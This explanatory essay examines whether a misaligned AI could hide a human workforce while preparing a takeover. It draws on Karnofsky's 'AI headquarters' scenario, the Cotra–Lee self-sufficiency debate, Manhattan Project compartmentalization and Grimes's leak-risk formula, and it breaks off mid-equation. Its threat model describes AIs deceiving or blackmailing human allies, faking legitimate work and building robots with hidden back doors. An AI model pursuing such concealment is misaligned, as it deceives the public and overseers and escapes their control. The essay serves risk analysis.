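# Could a misaligned AI keep a large human workforce secret?

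## Why would a misaligned AI need human workers, and how many?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Developers shape today's systems by rewarding behavior they can observe, and good behavior in tests is only partial evidence of what a capable system will do when it meets opportunities the tests did not offer. Researchers who worry about this have tried to work out how such a system could take control away from people altogether, and they keep running into the difficulty that software cannot do physical work by itself. An AI may write, plan, trade and break into computers, but people run the factories that make chips, the power plants that generate electricity and the mines that produce copper.

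In some accounts of AI takeover, the AI hires people, perhaps thousands, to build robots or facilities until it no longer needs them. Many of these workers would presumably quit or tell someone if they knew they were working for a misaligned AI. A secret takeover would therefore require that the workers not find out and that no one else notice what they are doing.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, offers a way to measure how much AIs depend on people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. Cotra argues that just to keep running, the AIs would have to operate large numbers of robots to repair power lines, chips and the buildings around them. To grow, they could at first make their code more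 efficient and run more copies on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, they would have to extract high-purity quartz from specialized mines, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%. A combine harvester, for example, harvests nothing without a farmer. She describes three thresholds that AI could eventually cross. At "adequacy", machines alone can just barely produce something. At "parity", losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. An AI that wanted to expand would need human workers until its supply chain reached adequacy, and it would still gain from employing them until supremacy.

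Cotra expects AI research to pass these thresholds before chip and power production does, because research happens on computers while production also requires machines in many places. If she is right about the order, a human workforce will matter most in the period when AI systems can do first-rate science but can't yet supply themselves with chips and power.

### The headquarters scenario

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a takeover of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes. He sets aside why AIs would turn on humanity and asks only whether they could win. The AIs in his scenario don't need to be smarter than people. He estimates that whoever trains the first system able to do any remote worker's job could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That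 is more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google.

Even a population of that size would be vulnerable if its hostility became obvious, because people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. So the AIs need property they control, where they can run servers and factories, do research and build robots. Karnofsky calls this an "AI headquarters."

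In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs get a headquarters through human allies, whom they win over by deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment later. The AIs give these allies valuable inventions and ways of making money, and the allies rent servers and buy property in return. Karnofsky thinks the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger or respond to it, because humans formally own the headquarters. Alternatively, AIs working for a company could fake signs of profitable work while using its servers as their base. Either way, the AIs use the headquarters to earn money, buy more property and build more factories. At some point, people manufacture large numbers of robots with hidden back doors that let the AIs take control of them later.

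Karnofsky describes all this as necessarily speculative and offers it as illustration. He mentions the people who make the robots only in the phrase "(unwitting, or allied) humans", and doesn't say how many there would be or how long the arrangement would have to last.

That phrase covers two kinds of people. Allies know that an AI is in charge and help anyway. Unwitting workers do the work without knowing its real purpose or who directs it. The phrase leaves out semi-witting workers, who suspect that someone is hiding something but carry on, such as a courier who has begun to wonder what is in the parcels. A workforce of thousands would probably include some of them.

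Labor is also only one of the resources a misaligned AI could use, and the others can partly replace it. The more factories, vehicles and power grids already run without people, the fewer people the AI has to recruit. It could get human labor through payment, promises of future rewards, persuasion or threats. Payment best suits an unwitting workforce, because paid workers need no explanation beyond a job description, while someone being blackmailed knows that something is wrong. But outsiders would still notice the large buildings, machinery and deliveries that manufacturing requires.

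A misaligned AI would need human workers at the start, because people would have to help build the first really capable robots. AI systems could design the robots and manage the builders. *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes "AI-directed human labour" as the first stage of a rapid industrial expansion, followed by fully autonomous robot factories and, eventually, atomic-scale manufacturing.

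Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described that opening stage in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. In his description, a superintelligent AI watches through an unskilled worker's phone, says where each part goes, and corrects every mistake. He calls such a worker a "moist robot". He imagines "paying millions of people" at first, in special economic zones and converted car factories, but this industry operates openly. In AI 2027, the scenario he wrote with colleagues, the United States orders the robots and the AI lies only about its aims.

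### From a thousand people to tens of millions

In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee tried to quantify AI's dependence on human workers. Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI, and years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots have made him skeptical of predictions about how soon robots will be ready. Cotra asked him whether AI could reach a weaker milestone many years before full self-sufficiency. In this scenario, a thousand people would keep an AI population going by doing unskilled physical work, wearing cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI told them what to do.

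Lee agreed that it would come at least a decade sooner, but he rejected the number and thought it would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand workers were enough, he argued, the AI would hardly need humans, because it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

Cotra then explained that her thousands of people would work alongside millions of robots, in something like today's most automated factories, where a person still picks things up and puts them down at the edges of the process. Lee still thought that was too few people, because the tasks left for humans are scattered across the world and one small group cannot cover them. Somebody has to climb the telephone pole, crawl under the floor to connect the fiber, or be at one particular mine in Chile to do the 1% of the job that the machine there cannot. When pressed for a total, he said he did not know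 whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

Cotra's and Lee's estimates differ because they assume different robots and a different economy. Cotra assumes general-purpose robots that do nearly everything, and she thinks software is the main limit on today's humanoids, which AI progress would fix. She also assumes that the human workers need no expertise, because the AI supplies it through an earpiece. Lee assumes that the AI has to maintain something like a modern economy, with its enormous range of products and inputs, and that automation will continue to do 95% to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person.

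He also doubts that the expertise is available to pass on. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan have knowledge about particular machines that exists only in their heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on exactly this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could relearn much of it by trial and error. Whether an AI needs such specialists affects how it could recruit a hidden workforce, since hiring anybody with a phone is very different from finding several hundred people with a rare skill whose colleagues would wonder where they had gone.

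Neither figure comes from a count. Cotra says she would like to see a map of the whole AI supply chain that shows what people do and what machines do. Without one, she guesses that tens of millions of people keep the current AI population running. Lee did not dispute that guess, but they disagree about how fast the number will fall. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

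Cotra and Lee estimate how many people it takes to sustain an AI population that can rely on nobody else, so their numbers don't carry over directly to the secrecy question. A hidden project inside a working human economy can buy its steel, chips and electricity like any other customer. Nobody has to deceive a miner in Chile who sells to a trader and never knows where the metal ends up. The project would have to deceive only its own workers, such as those who construct its buildings and staff its production lines, and there may be far fewer of them. How many depends on what they are building, and nobody in this debate has produced an estimate.

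A secret workforce of a few thousand people might build a robot factory, but the AI would still depend on the tens of millions who run everything else. The robots would have to multiply a great deal before the AI could survive an open break with humanity. Cotra says that whether the AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000 matters a lot for judging the threat, because somewhere in the thousands or hundreds a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough. Lee expects slow progress in robotics, which would mean the AI needed more people, and for longer.

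Lee also said, almost in passing, that he doubted people would put up with taking orders from an AI through an earpiece, and that he hoped they wouldn't. This objection assumes that the workers know an AI is in charge. Workers can't tell from a voice in an earpiece whether a human manager is behind it, and those who believe one is would see nothing unusual in the arrangement. Lee's doubt therefore counts heavily against an AI that rules openly, but it counts against the headquarters scenario only if the workers find out.

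### How many robots there are

An AI that wanted robot bodies today would find few. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), citing the market researcher Counterpoint, reported on December 4 that manufacturers had shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Omdia, another research firm, counted a little over 13,000 for all of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) projected more than 50,000 for all of 2026.

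These figures count shipments, which may lag behind production. AgiBot, the largest maker, said it had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The counts also differ. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of the year, while Counterpoint found about 22,000 worldwide in the same period. The two may define "humanoid" differently. Even the higher count is tiny compared with a human workforce of tens of millions.

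Few of the humanoid robots do industrial work, either. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% of those shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 robots in those six months. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

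If shipments doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, the running total would pass one million in 2030 and ten million in 2033, and shipments have recently been growing faster than that. This total overstates how many robots would be in use, because it assumes that none ever stop working. Lee complains that current hardware wears out and costs too much to repair, while a human body can keep working for decades. But the total also leaves out the robot arms, autonomous vehicles and mining machines that Kokotajlo expects to do much of the work. Still, for the next few years, an AI that needed millions of capable bodies would have to use humans for nearly all of them.

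### Site, purpose, director

"Keeping the workforce secret" can mean three things. A hidden site is a facility that outsiders do not know exists. A hidden purpose means that outsiders know about a facility but have a false account, or none, of what it is for. A hidden director is a person or system that runs the project while others either believe somebody else does or do not know who does.

A homeowner who puts a small building at the bottom of the garden could hide its site, its purpose or its director. The site is hidden if a tall hedge keeps the neighbors from knowing the building is there. Only the purpose is hidden if they can all see the building but the owner calls it a home office while a tenant lives in it. The director is hidden if everyone knows it is a rented flat but deals with a letting agent and has no idea who the landlord is.

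A project can lose one of these secrets and keep the others. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, put up whole towns that nobody living nearby could miss, but it kept their purpose secret. Karnofsky's headquarters is registered property, so the site need not be secret. Its workers may know that they are making robots, and may even know who the customers are, but they must not learn that the robots have back doors or that an AI stands behind the legal owners. The scenario depends mostly on hiding the director and the part of the purpose that a person on the assembly line would have little occasion to see.

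A leak is any disclosure of protected information, whether or not anyone acts on it. If the plumber tells a friend that the "home office" has a shower and a full kitchen, that is a leak even if the friend does nothing about it. Exposure happens when someone able to stop the project learns its real purpose or director, as when the town's building inspector finds out that somebody lives in the office. The inspector could find this out without the plumber's leak, for example by noticing a second mailbox by the gate.

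The headquarters has to stay secret only until nobody is able to stop it. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines a late stage at which outsiders can plainly see that the AIs there seek autonomy and are accumulating resources, though the full scale of the threat remains ambiguous. By then the site may have enough weapons and human allies that governments hesitate to attack it, so discovery would come too late to count as exposure.

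## How secret was the Manhattan Project to its own workers?

People who argue that thousands of people can work on something without knowing what it is often cite the Manhattan Project. The US Army ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves. Scientists designed the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and several enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) found from a once-secret personnel report that employment peaked at 125,310 people in June 1944.

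That figure leaves out everyone who had already quit or had not yet arrived. Wellerstein reads about 610,000 hires off a graph in the same report, which runs to the end of 1946. He estimates about 485,000 of them had joined by August 1945, when the United States dropped the bombs. Anyone who left and came back may be counted twice.

More people at Oak Ridge than at any other site ran machinery every day without knowing what it did. When the war ended, only four towns in Tennessee were larger than Oak Ridge, whose plants were using one-seventh of the country's electricity, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the website Atomic Archive. The Army kept this town of 75,000 people off official maps.

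### A shift at the calutrons

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that would fuel the bomb. Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant separated it from the heavier uranium-238 with 1,152 electromagnetic machines called calutrons, a type Iraq also built in secret decades later. Bill Wilcox, a chemist at Y-12, explains the process in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Y-12 Plant*. Each machine vaporized a uranium compound, charged it and shot it through a vacuum tank between powerful magnets, which bent the stream into a semicircle. The heavier particles swung a little wider, so the two kinds entered separate slits about a quarter of an inch apart. After three or four days, workers took the machine apart, cleaned it out and began again.

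The operators sat elsewhere, at the control panels. According to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, there were about 10,000 of them, all young women, many just out of high school. Ruth Huddleston told the Atomic Heritage Foundation in 2018, in *Ruth Huddleston's Interview*, that she sat on a stool for eight hours at a time. If a needle drifted too far either way, she brought it back, and if she couldn't, she called a supervisor. She seldom got up except for the bathroom or a drink, because the machine could go out of order as soon as she left it.

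Patricia Hansard started at Y-12 at about eighteen. In a 1965 conversation that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History published as *Patricia Hansard's Interview*, she compared her panel to a big telephone switchboard with knobs. She worked rotating day, evening and night shifts, copying some meter readings onto a clipboard every thirty minutes and others every hour. Another operator, Gladys Evans, told the museum that the skill was in pushing the needle as high as it would go without making the machine "pop off", which turned on a blue light and brought the foreman over.

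Instructors taught the women how to do this but not why. Sixty years later, Gladys Owens could still recite how her training class ended. According to the plant historian's account in the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*, a man who was obviously in authority said he could tell them how to do the job but not what it was, and that "if our enemy gets it first, God help us!"

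Ted Rockwell, who belonged to a unit that dealt with problems at the electromagnetic plant, said the operators heard only that they were making "some sort of a catalyst" that would matter in the war. The official history *Security and the Manhattan Project*, by the National Counterintelligence Center, confirms that officials invented a plausible but misleading explanation of the process and product for people at the plant. The meters also revealed little, because engineers adjusted them as the uranium going into the machines became richer, so that the operators always aimed for the same reading.

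Their ignorance doesn't seem to have hurt their work. At Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence invented the calutron, only scientists and engineers had ever run one, and Lawrence reluctantly accepted the young women because of the labor shortage. Alyssa Moore of the National Archives writes in *The Calutron Girls* that he then set up a friendly contest between the women and his own experts, and the women won. According to the Park Service, they won because the scientists overthought their adjustments and tried to fix problems themselves, while the women reported them. Kokotajlo's worker with an AI in one ear would have a similar job, which is mainly to follow instructions carefully after someone better informed has done the thinking.

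### Who knew what

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the project's regulations had two basic rules. People could receive information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much of it as their jobs required. Managers were to divide employees into small teams that did not inspect or discuss each other's work.

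The Army applied the same idea to blueprints and purchasing. It broke up plant blueprints so that no one person would learn much from them. It told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and it had plant managers split raw material orders among several suppliers. Nobody traveled between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

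This meant that workers knew very different amounts about the project. Hansard doubted that even ten or twelve people at Oak Ridge had known what they were making, but that must be too low, because chemists handled the material and it's hard to do chemistry on a substance without knowing what it is. In *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Wilcox recalled that he worked with uranium but could call it only "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Manhattan Project*, a soldier who worked as a technician at Y-12 remembered that his superiors encouraged him to learn everything his job required and discouraged him from learning anything else. A person could know what the material was without knowing about the bomb, though a good physicist could probably have worked it out from a hint.

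The people who designed the bomb could not work with as little information as the people who watched the needles. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the project by eighteen months, because people who held two halves of an idea never met. Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after a month and said the policy was like working with three hands tied behind his back. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted on weekly meetings where scientists could discuss each other's problems. Groves thought compartmentalization made people more efficient because it kept them at their own work. Both sides had a point. A worker can keep a needle in place without knowing much else, but ignorance does great harm when nobody yet knows what the task should be.

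### Smokestacks without smoke

Workers at Oak Ridge noticed many things that seemed odd. George Turner, who managed some of them, said on a radio program in 1947 that one man came to him after two months and announced that he was leaving. The man had watched two smokestacks every day and had never seen any smoke. "There's something funny going on around here," he said. The stacks were air intakes. Others noticed that freight cars kept arriving full and leaving empty. The cars brought uranium, and they left empty because the product weighed so little. The Y-12 plant produced only 140 pounds of uranium-235 in all of 1944 and 1945.

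On the same program, Mary Anne Bufard described working in a laundry, where all day she held washed uniforms up to a special instrument and sent them back to be washed again if she heard clicking. She was checking for radiation, but the job made no sense to her. Bill Ragan spent three years in a room with fifty or sixty other men, turning one valve whenever a dial reached 100 and another when it fell to zero.

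Without facts, people made up their own explanations, which security officials collected. According to one rumor, Eleanor Roosevelt had set up the town as a socialist community, a prototype for a Communist America. When an Army captain brought Tennessee's governor, Prentice Cooper, the proclamation that closed the site to the state's authority, Cooper called the place an experiment in socialism and tore the paper up.

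These people had seen real evidence, and their guesses were still wildly wrong. Someone who knew about radioactivity and enriched uranium could easily have connected the silent smokestacks with the clicking laundry, but very few people in 1944 had that knowledge, so workers could notice that something was strange without knowing what it was.

Most of the project's workers were semi-witting in at least one sense. They knew there was a secret, because the Army told them so. Billboards on the road to the plant reminded them not to repeat what they saw or heard there. Turner couldn't explain the smokestacks, but he could say that the explanation was a military secret, an answer that an employer pretending to have no secret can't give.

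Some operators remember being barely curious about their work. "We didn't ask," Hansard said. "We didn't pry." She had taken the job partly because it paid better than anything else in the city, and she knew it would help the war. At 92, Huddleston said she had begun to ask herself why she and her coworkers had never wondered aloud what they were doing. Workers also had reason not to ask. According to the National Park Service, several women said coworkers had suddenly disappeared from their jobs, often after asking too many questions. During training, Huddleston's instructors had warned her class about fines and immediate dismissal.

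Most of these recollections date from twenty to seventy years after the war. By then everybody knew the project had built the atomic bomb, and not having known at the time made a good story. Workers who guessed correctly in 1944 had strong reasons to keep quiet and would have left little trace, so nobody knows how many there were.

### Turnover and softball

Many workers left the project, as Turner's unhappy worker may have done. Wellerstein found that he could reproduce the total number of hires by assuming that the project replaced about 17% of its workers every month. Monthly turnover in construction also averaged 17% at Oak Ridge, and it averaged 20% at Hanford. At 17% a month, an employer has to hire about twice its workforce every year to stay the same size. The people who ran the Oak Ridge plants left at a lower rate of 6.6% a month, which still meant hiring replacements equal to about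 four-fifths of that workforce each year.

Since employment peaked at about 125,000, at least 360,000 of the estimated 485,000 wartime hires must have left by August 1945. They were free to describe what they had seen, but most had probably poured concrete or laid pipe and could reveal little beyond the size of the site. The Army's secret survived this turnover because most of those who left had never known it. It would not have survived if it had depended on keeping every worker on site.

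Wellerstein also gives the reasons recorded for resignations from construction work at Hanford. Illness accounted for 26%, moving away for 19% and another job for 14%. The rest were working conditions, sickness in the family, living conditions, military service and wages. These categories add up to 100%, and none is suspicion or secrecy. The man with the smokestacks would presumably have been counted under "working conditions", so the figures don't rule out that secrecy drove people away, but they suggest that mud, crowding and illness were bigger problems.

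Managers thought secrecy was bad for morale. Oak Ridge's Recreation and Welfare Association reported that workers never saw the results of their labor and so had nothing to take pride in. It turned to sports as a remedy, and Oak Ridge came to have 81 softball teams in ten leagues, 26 touch football teams, and tournaments in games ranging from badminton to horseshoes. At Hanford, the officer in charge told Army inspectors that people were quitting simply because they had nothing to do in their free time, according to a December 1944 report published by the National Security Archive. Hanford had set up a similar association in September 1944.

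### What got out

The secret leaked often. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, an internal account that Groves commissioned in late 1944, records more than 1,500 Army investigations of "loose talk" or leaked information since September 1943. It also records corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* describes most of the leaks as apparently inadvertent. These figures include only the cases that agents heard about. They are small for a workforce of several hundred thousand, but one leak can be enough to expose a secret if the right person hears it.

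In 1943, several Protestant clergymen in the South alarmed the Army by preaching that tiny amounts of uranium-235 held devastating energy, but that the power of God was greater. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. A young secretary at Oak Ridge wrote to her uncle that the war would soon be over once "the product" was finished, then left the letter on a bus. She lost her job, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF: A Secrecy Sieve*.

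Press reports revealed parts of the project in 1943. Business Week ran an item about the laundry at Oak Ridge under the words "Secret Project's Wash". It mentioned the many disabled people who worked there and called the place "probably the Army's most secret project". When James Conant, one of the program's scientific leaders, sent it to Groves that August, Groves replied that he had taken steps but that the press had to remain free. Late that year, a Washington Post columnist reported that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. At almost the same time, several Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft system saying that the Clinton Engineer Works, the official name of the Oak Ridge site, was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship got both stories withdrawn before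 they spread far.

Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, ranks first an article in the Cleveland Press of March 13, 1944. After a vacation in New Mexico, the reporter John Raper wrote about a "Forbidden City" there. He named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge and reported that people had heard tremendous explosions. He had also heard that no mechanic there was allowed to finish a piece of work. He passed on local theories that Oppenheimer was developing poison gas, or a beam that would stop the engines of German planes.

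Raper never mentioned an atomic bomb. Wellerstein argues that a spy who was already thinking about nuclear weapons would still have been very interested in a secret laboratory under a theoretical physicist, since that combination narrows down what the laboratory could be working on. Groves stopped any follow-up and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

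According to the Army, Raper had collected gossip in Santa Fe and looked Oppenheimer up in *Who's Who*. Thousands of local construction workers had been to the site, and the staff shopped in town. The head of the school that used to occupy the land told the Army that everyone in Santa Fe knew about some sort of scientific project. People had lost interest after several months without learning anything more.

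In all these cases word of the site leaked, and sometimes part of its purpose did too. The National Counterintelligence Center writes that security officials never expected to keep such a vast project completely secret. They aimed to protect the scientific ideas, the industrial methods and the military objective.

### Who found out

The Soviet Union learned all three. Soviet agents found informants at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and counterintelligence officers caught several of them during the war. The more damaging spies were at Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, passed on information about the bomb. The project's own agents knew nothing about the espionage there until the late summer of 1945. Historians also rank Theodore Hall among the most important spies, and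 he admitted spying only after the United States declassified decoded Soviet messages that identified him, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

The officials responsible for the secret did not know how badly they had failed to keep it. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a confident claim in the project's internal history that prompt action had prevented any substantial amount of information from getting out. The same officials found no espionage by Germany or Japan, and no later evidence seems to have contradicted them, but their failure to see the extent of Soviet espionage is a reason to treat their confidence carefully.

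None of this stopped the project. The Soviet spying did not amount to exposure, because the Soviets could not stop the work and had good reason to keep quiet about how they knew of it. They used what they learned to build their own bomb. Germany and Japan would have liked to stop the project but apparently never found out about it. Wellerstein attributes this partly to luck, because many pieces of information about the project were available for an enemy to collect.

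Congress could have ended the project by refusing to pay for it. For two years the Army took the money from general engineering funds, but by early 1944 it expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues therefore briefed House leaders in February and Senate leaders in June. The leaders promised to get the money approved without discussion, and most other members accepted this.

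In February 1945, Representative Albert Engel of Michigan told the War Department that he had heard rumors of waste and wanted to see the sites. Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him not to object on the floor of the House, in return for a visit to some outlying installations. That May, Engel and four other congressmen toured Oak Ridge and came away convinced that the money had been well spent. People with the power to stop the project therefore did learn its purpose, but they learned it from the people running it, and they approved.

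### What the war supplied

The secrecy depended on the workers' cooperation, which the internal history attributes to patriotism, loyalty to the men who were fighting, and the argument that publicity would help the enemy. Security officers could not tell workers what the silence protected, so they had to ask them to take the need for it largely on faith. Hansard's brother was in the Navy, and Huddleston's boyfriend, whom she later married, was in Germany with the Army. When Hansard's coworkers had to walk to lunch through deep mud, she told them that the boys overseas had walked through worse.

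The government also controlled most of the places where outsiders might have learned more. It took the land at Oak Ridge by condemnation, a legal power to force a sale, and gave most of the roughly 1,000 families there about six weeks to leave, though some got only two. Their complaints about the prices reached Congress, and in August 1943 a House subcommittee held public hearings in two nearby towns. The hearings did not reveal that the Army was building a uranium plant on the land.

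Press censorship was voluntary and carried no fines. On June 28, 1943, Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or certain materials, including uranium and heavy water. Army staff eventually checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. The Army let papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some local news because censors pointed out that total silence about such large sites would attract more attention than a few harmless stories.

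Manhattan Project security extended to student journalism. Two intelligence officers summoned Abe Krash, who edited the University of Chicago's newspaper, because he had printed a profile of the physicist Arthur Compton. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Krash later called this preposterous in an interview, because anyone who had lunch in the university dining hall could see Enrico Fermi and other famous physicists at the next table.

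The project backed its appeals to patriotism with coercion. The Army checked people's backgrounds before hiring them, and Hansard waited three or four weeks for her clearance. Employees who talked got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. Counterintelligence had offices in eleven parts of the country and put undercover agents in the plants. Other agents posed as electricians, gamblers and hotel clerks, one of them for over two years at the same hotel. When investigators identified the people at Berkeley who were passing information to the Soviets, the laboratory fired them. The Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless work where it could watch them.

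*The Manhattan Project* points out that secrecy also freed Groves from ordinary peacetime politics, since he could count on money as long as the White House backed him. He could take farms, close roads and build a town without telling the governor why.

### Two readings of Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge shows that thousands of people can do demanding industrial work for a year or more without learning its purpose. Huddleston didn't need to know what her needle measured to do her job, and nobody near her was allowed to tell her. Those conditions, not the war, kept her from working it out. A peacetime factory can divide its work in much the same way, and many factory workers already know little about what happens to a part after it leaves their station.

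A misaligned AI might have some advantages over Groves. His worst leaks came from scientists who had to understand the bomb to design it. An AI that did its own design work would not need a human Los Alamos, so there would be fewer people worth recruiting as spies. A robot factory would also look less mysterious than Y-12. Workers would see motors and metal come in and robots go out, so they would have less reason to wonder what the factory was for. The back door that Karnofsky's AIs need to hide is in the software, so it produces no smoke or radiation for workers to notice.

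The war matters much more in explaining what people did with their suspicions. Workers at Oak Ridge put up with an obvious secret because they knew whose secret it was. They correctly believed that they were working for their own government, in a war that most of them wanted to win. Their situation was very different from that of a workforce that is wrong about its employer. People might trust a false employer just as much for as long as they believed in it, but nobody at Oak Ridge had to be fooled about who they were working for.

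A private company also can't draft an employee who talks into the military or ask every editor in the country to drop a subject. It may not need to if its cover story is good enough that nobody gets curious. But a worker who did have doubts about a misaligned AI's factory could take them to a government able to shut it down, whereas an Oak Ridge worker who reported the silent smokestacks to the FBI would have been talking to an agency that was helping to protect the project.

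## How does the chance of a leak grow with numbers and time?

The Manhattan Project survived more than 1,500 known leaks, but it was a single wartime project run by the army, so a more general estimate would help in judging other workforces. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed a formula for how quickly the risk of a leak rises as more people keep a secret for longer. He wanted to show that several popular conspiracy theories would require far too many people to stay quiet. He estimated, for example, that faking the moon landings would have required the silence of 411,000 people, NASA's peak workforce in 1965.

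### One person, then thousands

Suppose that one person knows a secret, and that p is the chance that this person gives it away in any one year, on purpose or by accident. The chance of keeping it is then 1 − p. If N people know and each behaves independently, the chance that they all keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them gives it away is therefore:

hazard = 1 − (1 − p)^N

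Grimes uses this number as the yearly hazard, the rate at which the secret fails. He assumes that failures arrive at random, the way statisticians model cars arriving at a traffic light, so a secret that has lasted ten years is neither safer nor weaker in its eleventh. If N stays constant, the chance that the secret has failed by year t is:

chance of failure = 1 − exp(−hazard × t)

If p is 4 in a million, the hazard for 125,000 people, roughly the Manhattan Project's workforce at its peak, is 0.39 a year, and the chance of a leak within three years is about 69%. For 5,000 people, the hazard is 0.02 a year, and the chance of a leak within two years is about 4%. Most of the gap comes from the number of people, since the larger group would still have a 54% chance of a leak within two years.

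Most leaks don't end a secret, but Grimes assumes that one is enough. So p makes sense only as the yearly chance that a given person exposes the secret.

### Where 4 in a million comes from

Grimes estimated p from three scandals. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the National Security Agency (NSA) mass surveillance program PRISM in 2013. Peter Buxtun, a Public Health Service employee, exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972. In that study, government doctors in Alabama observed Black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin even after it was known to cure the disease. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI's laboratory, exposed its unsound forensic tests in 1998.

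To estimate p from a scandal, Grimes needed to know the chance that it would have come out by the time it did. Nobody can know that chance, so he assumed it was at least 50% and solved the formula for p.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

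He used the lowest value, 4.09 in a million, to give the conspirators the best possible odds. Even so, he found that the chance of failure stays below 5% over five years only if no more than about 2,500 people know the secret. Over ten years, the limit is about 1,250.

The close agreement between PRISM and Tuskegee depends on how Grimes counted people. He used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 for PRISM and the 6,700 officers of the whole Public Health Service, at a recent staffing level, for Tuskegee, although that study mainly concerned the service's much smaller venereal disease division. Grimes acknowledges that these counts are too high, but he chose them because a larger N gives a smaller p, which again favors the conspirators.

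In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Martin Robbins (2017) objects that the number of people who knew about PRISM could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, p would be a hundred times higher, and a secret kept by 5,000 people would have an 82% chance of leaking within two years instead of 4%. Using the value of p from the FBI scandal, the chance is 76%. The same workforce can therefore look very safe or very likely to fail, depending on which scandal is used to estimate p and how many people are assumed to have known about it.

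Grimes accepts that p probably varies a lot between conspiracies, depending on how much the people involved have at stake. He holds it constant over time because he had no data on how it changes. It might fall as a secret stops mattering, or rise when employees lose their jobs and no longer fear their employer.

### A secret that became secret again

Three days after the paper appeared, a reader posting as nmrqip found an error in it (*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, 2016). Multiplying the hazard by time works only if the hazard stays the same, but Grimes had also applied the formula to groups that shrink as people die or disappear. In one example, 5,000 people start with the secret and half of those left disappear every ten years. With p at 5 in a million, his curve reached a 12% chance of failure after fourteen years and then went down.

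A cumulative chance can't go down, because a secret that has come out stays out. In medical terms, nmrqip wrote, the curve described dead patients coming back to life. Grimes thanked the reader within an hour and a half. In March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product with an integral, which adds up the hazard over time as it changes:

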